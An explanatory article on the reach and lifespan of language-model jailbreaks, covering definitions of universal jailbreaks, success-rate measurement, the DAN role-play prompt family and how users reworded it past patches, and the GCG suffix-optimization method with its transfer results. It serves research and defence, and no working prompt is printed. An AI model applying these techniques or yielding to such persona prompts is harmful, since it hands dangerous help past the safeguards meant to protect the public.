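# How widely and how long language-model jailbreaks work: universal versus bespoke attacks

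## What makes a jailbreak reusable and how its lifespan is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to what a user types. Their developers add safeguards meant to keep them from helping with tasks such as building weapons or writing malware. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what those safeguards should block.

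Most jailbreaks are ordinary text. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to the subject, describes users who ask the model to play a character free of its rules, hide the request in odd spellings or another language, or start with innocent questions and gradually move to the forbidden one. Some of these texts work for thousands of strangers, who paste them into a chat window with whatever question they like, while others take one person an afternoon to write and work for only one question. How widely and how long a jailbreak works determines how many people can misuse a model without any skill of their own.

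### The layers a jailbreak has to pass

The oldest safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, but it is weak on its own. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that many publicly known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models at the time. The report explains the extra protection that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives to models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

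That protection starts with safeguard classifiers, which are separate detectors that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and block a harmful exchange while it is under way. Anthropic uses another language model as the detector. Detectors can also monitor the model's written reasoning or its internal activity, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to all developers. The paper is the technical basis for a ranking of model safeguards by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

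Slower and more powerful detectors also search past conversations, where they don't have to keep up with a live chat, for people using or testing a jailbreak. An attacker can therefore get an answer and still lose the method within days. Anthropic also offered $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets. Some vetted customers may use the model without the classifiers, so someone who stole one of their access keys would bypass the classifiers too.

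Any published result holds only for the particular set of defences it was tested against. Timm and colleagues point out that companies that host their own models usually add defences beyond the model's training. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, controls everything around it and has only the refusal training to overcome.

### Reach across requests, models and time

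Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant that must never reveal how a novel ends. In January, a customer writes a prompt disguised as a proofreading job, with a gap for the title. She tries it with a hundred titles and gets ninety endings, so the prompt has wide reach across requests. It also works on a rival shop's assistant, which runs on a different model. Researchers call this transfer, meaning that a jailbreak works on a model other than the one it was made for. In June, the prompt still works at the first shop, so it also has reach across time. Having one of these properties doesn't imply having the others. The same prompt might have revealed ninety endings at the first shop and none at its rival, or worked at both shops for only two days.

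Copying the paragraph and changing only the title is string-level reuse. Once the shop blocks that wording, customers can keep the idea of a proofreading job and write a new prompt around it, which is technique-level reuse. This takes more effort, but it is harder for the shop to stop because there is no fixed text to block. A bespoke attack fits one request and one conversation. For example, a customer who wants the ending of a detective story might chat for half an hour about the butler's alibi, fitting each question to the last answer, until the assistant confirms the murderer. His transcript won't help with any other novel. Whether it would work on another model or three months later is mostly unknown, because hardly anyone reruns such conversations. The line between bespoke attacks and techniques is also blurry, since part of his attack becomes a technique if he approaches his next novel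 in the same roundabout way.

Timm and colleagues took most of their attack methods from papers, code repositories and forums but rewrote nearly all of them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts in wide circulation. They believed the underlying techniques would still work in new wording. They did not test this assumption by running the original texts beside the rewritten ones, so it is weaker evidence than a measured decline in the original texts' success would be.

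The way someone produces an attack doesn't determine how widely it works. Some methods search against a live target, changing the text after every response until something works. Timm and colleagues left these methods out of their test because the search is resource-intensive, but it can produce a string that works on many requests.

### What counts as universal

"Universal" usually refers to reach across requests. Beyond that its users disagree.

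In academic work on optimized attacks, "universal" describes how an attack is built and applied. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, followed a 2023 method in which an algorithm tunes a suffix, a string of characters added to the end of a request. They tuned one suffix on 25 harmful requests and scored it on a separate set. The suffix is universal because it stays the same for every request, regardless of how many it unlocks. The researchers separately tested transfer, which is whether a suffix works on models it wasn't tuned on. They tuned each suffix on two models that accept both images and text, then tried it on 14 others, where a single suffix's success rate could range from 0 to 100%.

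In 2025, Anthropic defined a "highly effective universal jailbreak" as one that gets detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain. It treats both breadth and quality as matters of degree. The definition is based on the threat of an untrained person trying to build a weapon. Anthropic expected that person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one answer would not help them much. A jailbreak can meet the definition and still take effort to reuse. In a public challenge on an earlier system, participants had to get passing answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. They carried a technique from one question to the next, but those who had passed seven still needed at least three hours of active work for the eighth.

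In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, half narrowly technical and half plainly malicious. A response counts as a success only if automated graders find that it complies, stays on the subject, and contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI calls such an attack a "reusable key" in its post for general readers, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and found such keys for two of the four models it ranked.

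A method that gets full answers to 60% of the questions in a domain is universal under Anthropic's 2025 definition but not under FAR.AI's. A suffix that works on 30% of requests is universal under the academic definition. None of the three definitions requires a jailbreak to work on a second model or for a minimum length of time.

Anthropic's later wording is looser. Writing about Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. It described a non-universal jailbreak as one that elicits some information in specific circumstances. These descriptions give no percentage threshold between the two. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observed that the severity of one bypass that June remained contested.

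Some newer schemes drop the yes-or-no label and grade breadth as one quality among several. In a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores the number of distinct offensive tasks a technique works on separately from how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide of a program that pays for jailbreak reports, splits reach further:

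Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × danger of the output)

Two-fifths of the score therefore depends on transfer, which the usual definitions of "universal" leave out. The formula has no term for time, which appears in Anthropic's draft only as a possible reason to raise a score when a flaw will take long to patch. According to Kumari, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has also released a first common framework for the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

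### Attack success rate

A threshold such as 75% is only as good as the rate behind it. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack succeeds as judged by a stated grader. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the name misleading, because published rates generally count requests and not attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common formula. For n requests with up to K attempts at each, it amounts to:

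ASR = (requests with at least one attempt that the grader marks as a success) / n

The number of attempts can affect the measured success rate as much as the attack does. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 5%, that chance is about 64% for 20 attempts and more than 99% for 100.

Real requests do not share one p, so the average success rate of a single attempt does not determine how much repeated attempts help. If the 5% average comes from one request in twenty that always succeeds and nineteen that never do, twenty attempts still give 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in two of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near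 20%, but success in at least one of 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests moved from practically no chance to a small one.

Chouldechova and colleagues also criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first rate used the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second used a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which attack is better. The researchers also sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts, though under a different grader. Part of the 83% probably comes from mild requests in the test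 set, such as one for tips on adult dating apps. Even so, repeated sampling seems to account for much of the success of sophisticated attacks that get dozens of tries.

The choice of grader can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and judged the responses in three ways. The crudest method checks for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if there are none. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model instructed to score whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. Across the 150 combinations of model and request, the success rates for three of the attacks and for unmodified requests were as follows.

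| Input | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unmodified request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the crude check and last under the language-model grader. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help. The classifier and the language-model grader disagree in opposite directions on translation and on fiction, so neither is consistently stricter than the other.

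Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once according to the crude check, half did according to the language model's scores, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. With one try per request, both automated graders had put the success rate at 0%. The study covers few requests, and the researchers neither repeated the full experiment nor validated the graders independently. The results are good evidence of how much the measured success rate can change with the number of tries and the grader, but poor evidence of how strong any of these attacks is against a current product.

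Errors in the grader also distort comparisons in a way that overall accuracy does not reveal. Let α be the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is:

expected ASR = (share of real successes the grader catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's outputs.

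The same formula applies to FAR.AI's threshold. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 attempts and found that their automated graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates held for every attack, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. Their method is therefore more likely to miss a universal jailbreak than to report a false one. A second check helps when false alarms are the bigger concern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, used an independent second check on every apparent success.

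### Measuring how long a jailbreak lasts

The lifespan of a jailbreak runs from its first known success until its success rate on the maintained system falls below a stated level. The rate usually falls because of a patch, meaning any change the developer makes to the model, a classifier or a filter in order to stop a known jailbreak. An attack whose success rate drops from 90% to 30% has reached the end of its lifespan if the stated level is 50%, but not if it is 10%. A technique can also outlast a particular string that uses it. After the bookshop blocks the proofreading paragraph, the technique behind it may keep working for months.

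One way to measure lifespan is to test an attack on old snapshots, the dated and fixed versions of a model that some developers keep available. A researcher can run the same attack on the January, April and July versions, with the same requests and the same grader. This isolates changes in the model, but it misses the classifiers and filters that surrounded each version when it was current, because the developer may have since replaced them or switched them off. The record also ends when developers retire the snapshots. Comparing successive releases is a rougher substitute. When Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, universal jailbreaks had disappeared from one domain and persisted in the others. But a new release differs from the old one in many ways, so the attack may have failed for reasons other than a patch. Nobody can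 patch a fixed copy of a model's weights after release, so an attack that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on it.

Repeated tests of the live product come closer to what a user meets, since they run through every layer. Their precision depends on the schedule. If an attack works on 1 March and fails on 1 April, it stopped working at some unknown point in between, and the tester seldom learns which layer stopped it. Ten straight refusals don't show that a jailbreak has stopped working, because an attack that still succeeds one time in twenty will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing such an attack succeed at least once needs 59 attempts. That many attempts may trigger the monitoring layer and so help bring on the patch.

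The easiest way to measure a jailbreak's lifespan is by its time in circulation. A researcher collects posts from forums and chat groups and counts the days between a prompt's first and last appearance, without testing the prompt on a model. This measures how long people shared the prompt, which may be much longer or shorter than the time it worked. The data also overrepresent attacks that developers can find as easily as researchers can, so developers are likely to patch the exact wording of these attacks early.

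Another measure is the share of time that any working jailbreak is available. In May 2025, Anthropic estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks against its classifier-guarded models would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. It also said that it could often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, while attacks that expose a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. Under this estimate, a new jailbreak could appear every five to ten days if each lasted one day, but only every 50 to 100 days if each lasted ten. The estimate is the company's forecast about its own defences, not a count of actual days.

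It also covers only public jailbreaks. If someone finds a method and keeps it private, or sells it to a few discreet buyers, it won't appear in a collection of posts and outside testers can't rerun it. Private use also makes it uncertain when a jailbreak first worked, since the first known success may come long after the first real one. Anthropic thought a lasting private jailbreak unlikely, because its owner would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists looking for the same thing, and any buyers would have to resist reporting it for the reward. The company can search its stored conversations for signs that it was wrong, but outside researchers have no comparable records.

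## Role-play prompts shared online

The best-known reusable jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a role-play prompt that Reddit users wrote within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users paste in the same shared text, which asks ChatGPT to play a second chatbot with no rules, and then ask that character the forbidden question.

### DAN and its revisions

Accounts differ on who wrote DAN. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the first guide to a user named Seabout, who posted it on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT on 15 December 2022. Business Insider names another Reddit user, walkerspider, an electrical engineering student who spent about an hour on his prompt and posted it that month. He had seen others on the forum making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one, because he thought the restrictions also blocked harmless content. Neowin, citing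 a CNBC report, credits a number of Reddit users, which best fits the later versions, since many people contributed to them.

Know Your Meme describes a series of changes that made DAN more mischievous or got around OpenAI's countermeasures. By February 2023, users had reached version 5.0, which threatened ChatGPT with extinction (Gorrell, *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*). The fullest record of these revisions is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published at the security conference CCS in 2024), which studies 1,405 jailbreak prompts. In one DAN prompt from that collection, the character has points and loses some each time it refuses. Other versions ask for two answers, one ordinary and one in character, or include a phrase the user can repeat when ChatGPT drops the role.

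It was often unclear how well a version worked. According to Gorrell, the creator of DAN 5.0 offered two answers as proof, one claiming that the Earth looks purple from space and another endorsing violence and discrimination. The second clearly broke OpenAI's rules, but neither gave usable instructions for doing harm. Many of the prompts also told ChatGPT to make up an answer when it didn't know one. Shen and colleagues found that comments under shared prompts were often about whether the prompts worked.

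### Why a persona can override refusal training

Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and playing a character is an ordinary instruction. People ask chatbots to voice villains, run adventure games and write dialogue for criminals. *Evaluation empirique de la sécurisation et de l'alignement de ChatGPT et Gemini* (2025), a French study of jailbreaks on the two chatbots, attributes role-play attacks to the model's tendency to put the scenario ahead of a literal reading of the instructions. On this account, a harmful question written as a line in a story no longer looks much like the plain questions the model learned to refuse. A DAN prompt adds rules against the usual refusals, so the model can't refuse without breaking character.

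Shen and colleagues found indirect evidence for this explanation. When they mapped thousands of shared prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts for games and stories. A filter that judged prompts by their general meaning would therefore have trouble blocking the jailbreaks without also blocking the harmless prompts.

They also found that a persona could make a model refuse more often. An early version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 96.7% of questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, but only 89.6% on average with one. In one case, the researchers put a request for campaign emails inside a sexual role-play prompt. The model declined because its character existed only to satisfy men's desires. It had answered the same request in detail without the prompt, so the refusal came from the role rather than its safety training.

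### How Shen and colleagues collected the prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They relied mainly on users' own labels. On two of the Reddit forums, for example, they took posts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", extracted the prompts and checked them by hand. Of the 15,140 prompts they collected, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. Someone had presented each of the 1,405 prompts as a jailbreak, but some may never have worked.

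Most accounts that shared a jailbreak (632 of 803) did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4 and Google's Bard. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on websites such as FlowGPT, which offered prompts packaged with a model to run them on.

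The prompts also grew longer. They averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released updates. The correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant.

The researchers grouped the prompts by counting the single-character edits that separated each pair and linking pairs that were sufficiently alike. An algorithm then identified 131 sets of densely linked prompts, or "communities". About nine in ten sets had fewer than nine prompts, and these small sets lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts. The researchers concentrated on 11 larger sets, which lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts.

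The researchers call the original DAN and its close variants the "Basic" family. A second family, "Advanced", combines the role with other tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or claiming it is in a special developer mode. Its prompts average 934 tokens, compared with 426 for "Basic". Some families spread slowly because their users wanted to keep them private. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found Discord users asking each other to keep its prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

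### Success rates in 2023

For the main test, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 large families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions written by GPT-4, 30 for each of 13 activities that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They tried every combination five times on each of six models, making 107,250 attempts per model. They used another language model, ChatGLM, to judge whether each response answered the question. Once ChatGLM had been shown 15 labelled examples, its labels matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400 responses.

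The 55 prompts had an average ASR of 68.5% on GPT-3.5, and 15 of them exceeded 95%. Five exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each of these rates covers all 13 activities, so the five prompts worked on a very wide range of requests, at rates far above the 75% that FAR.AI later required in a single domain. Detectors offered little help at the time. OpenAI's moderation tool would have lowered the average on GPT-3.5 by about 9 percentage points, and two tools from other organizations would have lowered it by 3 and 2 points.

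The average success rates overstate the prompts' effect, because the models already answered many of the questions without them. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% without any jailbreak, largely because the test counted tailored legal and financial advice as forbidden. The effect is clearer on topics that GPT-3.5 normally refused, where the average success rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2% for fraud and from 5.3% to 51.7% for illegal activity. The prompts also transferred unevenly between models. On Google's PaLM 2, the best prompt reached 91.0%, but the average was 55.5%, hardly more than the 52.8% for the questions alone.

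A prompt family's popularity was a poor guide to which prompts a developer most needed to stop. Shen and colleagues suggest that families spread widely because their prompts work, but their results show only a weak link. They tested another 129 prompts from the smaller families on GPT-3.5 and found an average success rate of 64.4%, close to the 68.5% for the large families. The most effective prompts were more common in the large families, where 27% had success rates above 95%, compared with 12% in the small ones.

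### What the 240 days measure

In the study's most quoted finding, the earliest of the five best prompts stayed online for over 240 days. The researchers did not keep retesting it on ChatGPT during that time, so the figure shows how long the prompt circulated, not how long it worked. New prompts from two of the large families were still appearing in mid-December 2023, after OpenAI had released a version of GPT-3.5 that blocked most of the prompts in the study.

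The count can also start too late. The first "Basic" prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the guide that Know Your Meme describes. The guide appeared on r/ChatGPT, but the collection's prompts from that forum begin only in February.

Shen and colleagues' test on older versions of GPT-3.5 gives more evidence of how long the prompts worked. They ran the same prompts and questions on three dated snapshots of the model.

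| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Success rates barely changed between the March and June snapshots. On the November snapshot (version 1106), 39 of the 55 prompts from the large families (71%) fell below 10%, including those that had worked best before. If a "Basic" prompt from 8 January followed the average, it stopped working between 156 and 302 days after it first appeared in the collection. The 240 days fall inside that range, but the test can't narrow it. The test also covers only the model OpenAI offered to developers, and the ChatGPT website may have had other protections, or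 the same ones earlier. The last "Basic" prompt appeared on 11 October, almost four weeks before the November snapshot, and Shen and colleagues think continued patching may be why people stopped sharing these prompts.

### How the November patch seems to have worked

OpenAI did not say what it had changed. The success rate for questions without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so the new version was no stricter about the questions themselves. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions inside the blocked prompts, such as what one plus one makes, the model still refused. It was evidently reacting to the role-play text and not to the danger of the request. The researchers suspected a hidden safeguard against known jailbreaks. This could have been a separate filter that recognized the prompts or additional training that taught the model to refuse them, and the results fit either explanation.

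A patch of this kind does little harm to ordinary users, who have no reason to paste in a DAN prompt, but attackers can get around it by changing the wording. The researchers rewrote the blocked prompts in several ways, including translating them into Chinese and back, asking a language model to rephrase them, and adding random typos. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method.

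Even the highest of these averages is far below March's 68.5%, so the patch must have covered more than exact copies. The researchers also report that fewer than ten rewrites were usually enough to beat a prompt's previous success rate. That rate was under 10% for most prompts, so beating it did not mean the jailbreak worked reliably again.

Three prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version without any rewriting. All three came from the small families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. This would fit with OpenAI having built its patch from the most widely shared prompts, although three prompts out of 129 are too few to prove it. In this case, the results support the assumption that Timm and colleagues made. OpenAI had blocked widely shared texts, but some reworded versions still worked.

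The patch protected only those who used the new version. Any product still using the June snapshot remained vulnerable for as long as OpenAI offered that snapshot.

### Role-play prompts on newer models

Some of the 2023 prompts still work on models that anyone can download. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. They used 1,239 harmful questions, sent one message per attempt, and had a language model grade the results. A role-play prompt called AIM was among the three most successful. The name AIM is also the first keyword listed for one of the large prompt families that Shen and colleagues found, and that family first appeared in March 2023.

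Shukla and colleagues report an average of 73% for the best jailbreak and at least 60% for each of the top 16, so AIM's average lies between those figures. The questions succeeded 44% of the time with no jailbreak, so AIM added between 16 and 29 percentage points. Success rates also differed widely between models. Across all 70 jailbreaks, the rate was 75% on a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 9% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An old prompt may therefore fail on one downloadable model and work well on another.

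This matters less if an attacker can easily find out which prompt suits which model. Shukla and colleagues used learning algorithms that try jailbreaks on a set of practice questions and gradually favour those that succeed. On gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from OpenAI, the jailbreak that worked best on average across all models succeeded only 6% of the time, while the prompts that one of the algorithms chose succeeded 49% of the time. The algorithm found less obvious attacks in the existing collection and did not invent new ones.

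The researchers did little testing on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In a small trial on Grok, they used the preferences that the algorithm had learned on a Llama model and got a success rate of 21%. The rate varied with the settings and the time of day, and it covers a mixture of jailbreaks, not just role-play.

The original DAN text seems to have no published success rate on the leading closed models of 2026. Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt* describes a benchmark of 64 attack scenarios, some DAN-style, run on models from very small to frontier scale. The benchmark's makers were most surprised by how badly their automated graders had measured the results, so any figure for such prompts needs to be checked carefully against the models' answers. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem with nested fiction.

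Available evidence suggests that fixed texts now do poorly against these models. In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried attacks that need no technical skill on several popular chatbots. Most recent models flatly refused prompts in which the user posed as an expert. Fictional role-play still worked in some cases, though developers seemed to have made significant fixes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a related kind of attack, which disguises a request by a fixed method and does not adapt to the model's answers. Out of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Claude Fable 5. The study did not test DAN, but it shows that a fixed disguise now rarely works on these two models. The success rates of 95% and more from 2023 were for early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

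Jailbreaks still use role-play, alongside other techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to hide the request and the answer. The other nine used techniques such as role-play, inserted instructions and adversarial suffixes. Some of the 28 combined several methods.

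Fiction can still work when the attacker develops it over a conversation. SecurityWeek reported that the security company NeuralTrust got GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail without openly asking for instructions. The testers built a story over several messages, so that no single message looked harmful. The technique can be reused, but each new request needs its own conversation.

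## Optimized suffixes and their transfer between models

People wrote the role-play prompts by hand, but jailbreaks can also be found automatically. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that tunes a suffix added to a harmful request until a model answers the request. Most of these suffixes look like a jumble of words, word fragments and punctuation. The algorithm needs a model's weights, so an attacker can run it only on an open-weight model. To attack a closed model such as GPT-4, the attacker tunes a suffix on open models and hopes that it transfers.

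### How the search works

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its response with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun this way usually goes on to give the answer. The algorithm targets only the opening because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to produce one of them would be useless for any other request. The target includes the restatement because a search for "Sure" alone could produce a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

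For a request x and a suffix s, the algorithm tries to minimize this loss:

L(s) = −log p(target opening | x + s)

Here p is the probability that the model begins its response with the target opening. It is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. The loss is about 13.8 when p is one in a million and about 0.7 when p is one in two.

Suffixes are hard to optimize because a token can't change gradually. With 20 positions in the suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore starts with the gradient, which is calculated from the model's weights and estimates how each replacement would change the loss. The estimate is rough, so the algorithm uses it only to shortlist 256 tokens for each position. It then draws 512 replacements at random from the shortlists,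 runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps.

An older method, AutoPrompt, works in almost the same way as GCG, but at each step it picks one position to change in advance, while GCG compares replacements across all positions. With the same number of replacements tested per step, this difference raised the success rate from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG when the task was to make the open-weight model Vicuna output an exact harmful sentence.

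To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests that all carried the same suffix. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. To encourage transfer, they also added up the losses from several models:

total loss(s) = sum over models m and requests j of −log p_m(target opening_j | x_j + s)

A suffix that exploits a quirk of one request or one model scores poorly on this sum, so the search should favour suffixes that exploit what the requests and models have in common. A single suffix tuned on the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Vicuna succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests, and another tuned on the 7B chat version of Llama 2 succeeded on 84.

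### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues tuned two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models and two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They joined the three to make a fourth, longer suffix. They tried all four on 388 new requests, with one response per suffix on most models. On Google's PaLM 2, they sampled eight responses and counted a success if any of them complied.

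| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 (Instant) | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
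| At least one of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The same joined suffix worked on almost four-fifths of requests on GPT-3.5 and almost none on Claude 2. Changes that helped against one model hurt against another. Tuning the suffix on Guanaco as well raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification.

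The last row also depends on repeated attempts, with up to four responses allowed per request, or 32 on PaLM 2. On GPT-4, no single suffix succeeded on more than 35% of requests, and 8% of requests succeeded without any suffix.

The grading was also crude, because it relied on a check for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used the same method, and its list of phrases includes the single word "illegal". The check can therefore count a harmful answer as a refusal because it contains that word.

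More tuning did not always improve transfer. In the 500-step run on four open models, the suffix's success on closed models rose for roughly the first half and then began to fall. Zou and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, meaning that the suffix was adapting to peculiarities of those four models.

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 despite the suffixes, and nearly all of them then worked. These attacks relied mainly on the reusable suffix, with a small bespoke change to each request.

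### A wider test on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how reliably these suffixes transfer between models. "Universal" in the title refers to this transfer, not to whether one suffix works on many requests. They later retitled the paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) and made the claim more precise, saying that the suffixes do not transfer consistently.

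They used GCG on 13 open-weight models. First they recreated the three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had found effective, and tuned three suffixes on each. They replaced the refusal-phrase check with Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels responses as harmful or harmless. They reported only the increase over the success rate without a suffix, to exclude requests that a model would have answered anyway. They measured transfer on the same 25 requests they had used for tuning, which should have made success easier.

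Even so, the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B. The suffixes transferred to some extent to MPT and Guanaco 7B. Meade and colleagues then tuned 63 suffixes on 21 models or combinations of models. Suffixes tuned on other models barely transferred to Llama 2 7B or the Starling model, even from the best source. Suffixes tuned on Llama 2 7B did not work on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa.

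Meade and colleagues found that the type of safety training made the largest difference. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Suffixes transferred far more readily to those seven, although one of them, OpenChat, was also resistant.

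The most informative comparison is between two models built on the same base model, Llama 2 7B. One is the official chat version, and the other is a model that Meade and colleagues trained to imitate the chat version's responses. The imitator gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests. But GCG broke it within the first few steps of optimizing a suffix, while the official version was much harder to break. Training a model to imitate another's refusals therefore doesn't necessarily make it as resistant to suffixes.

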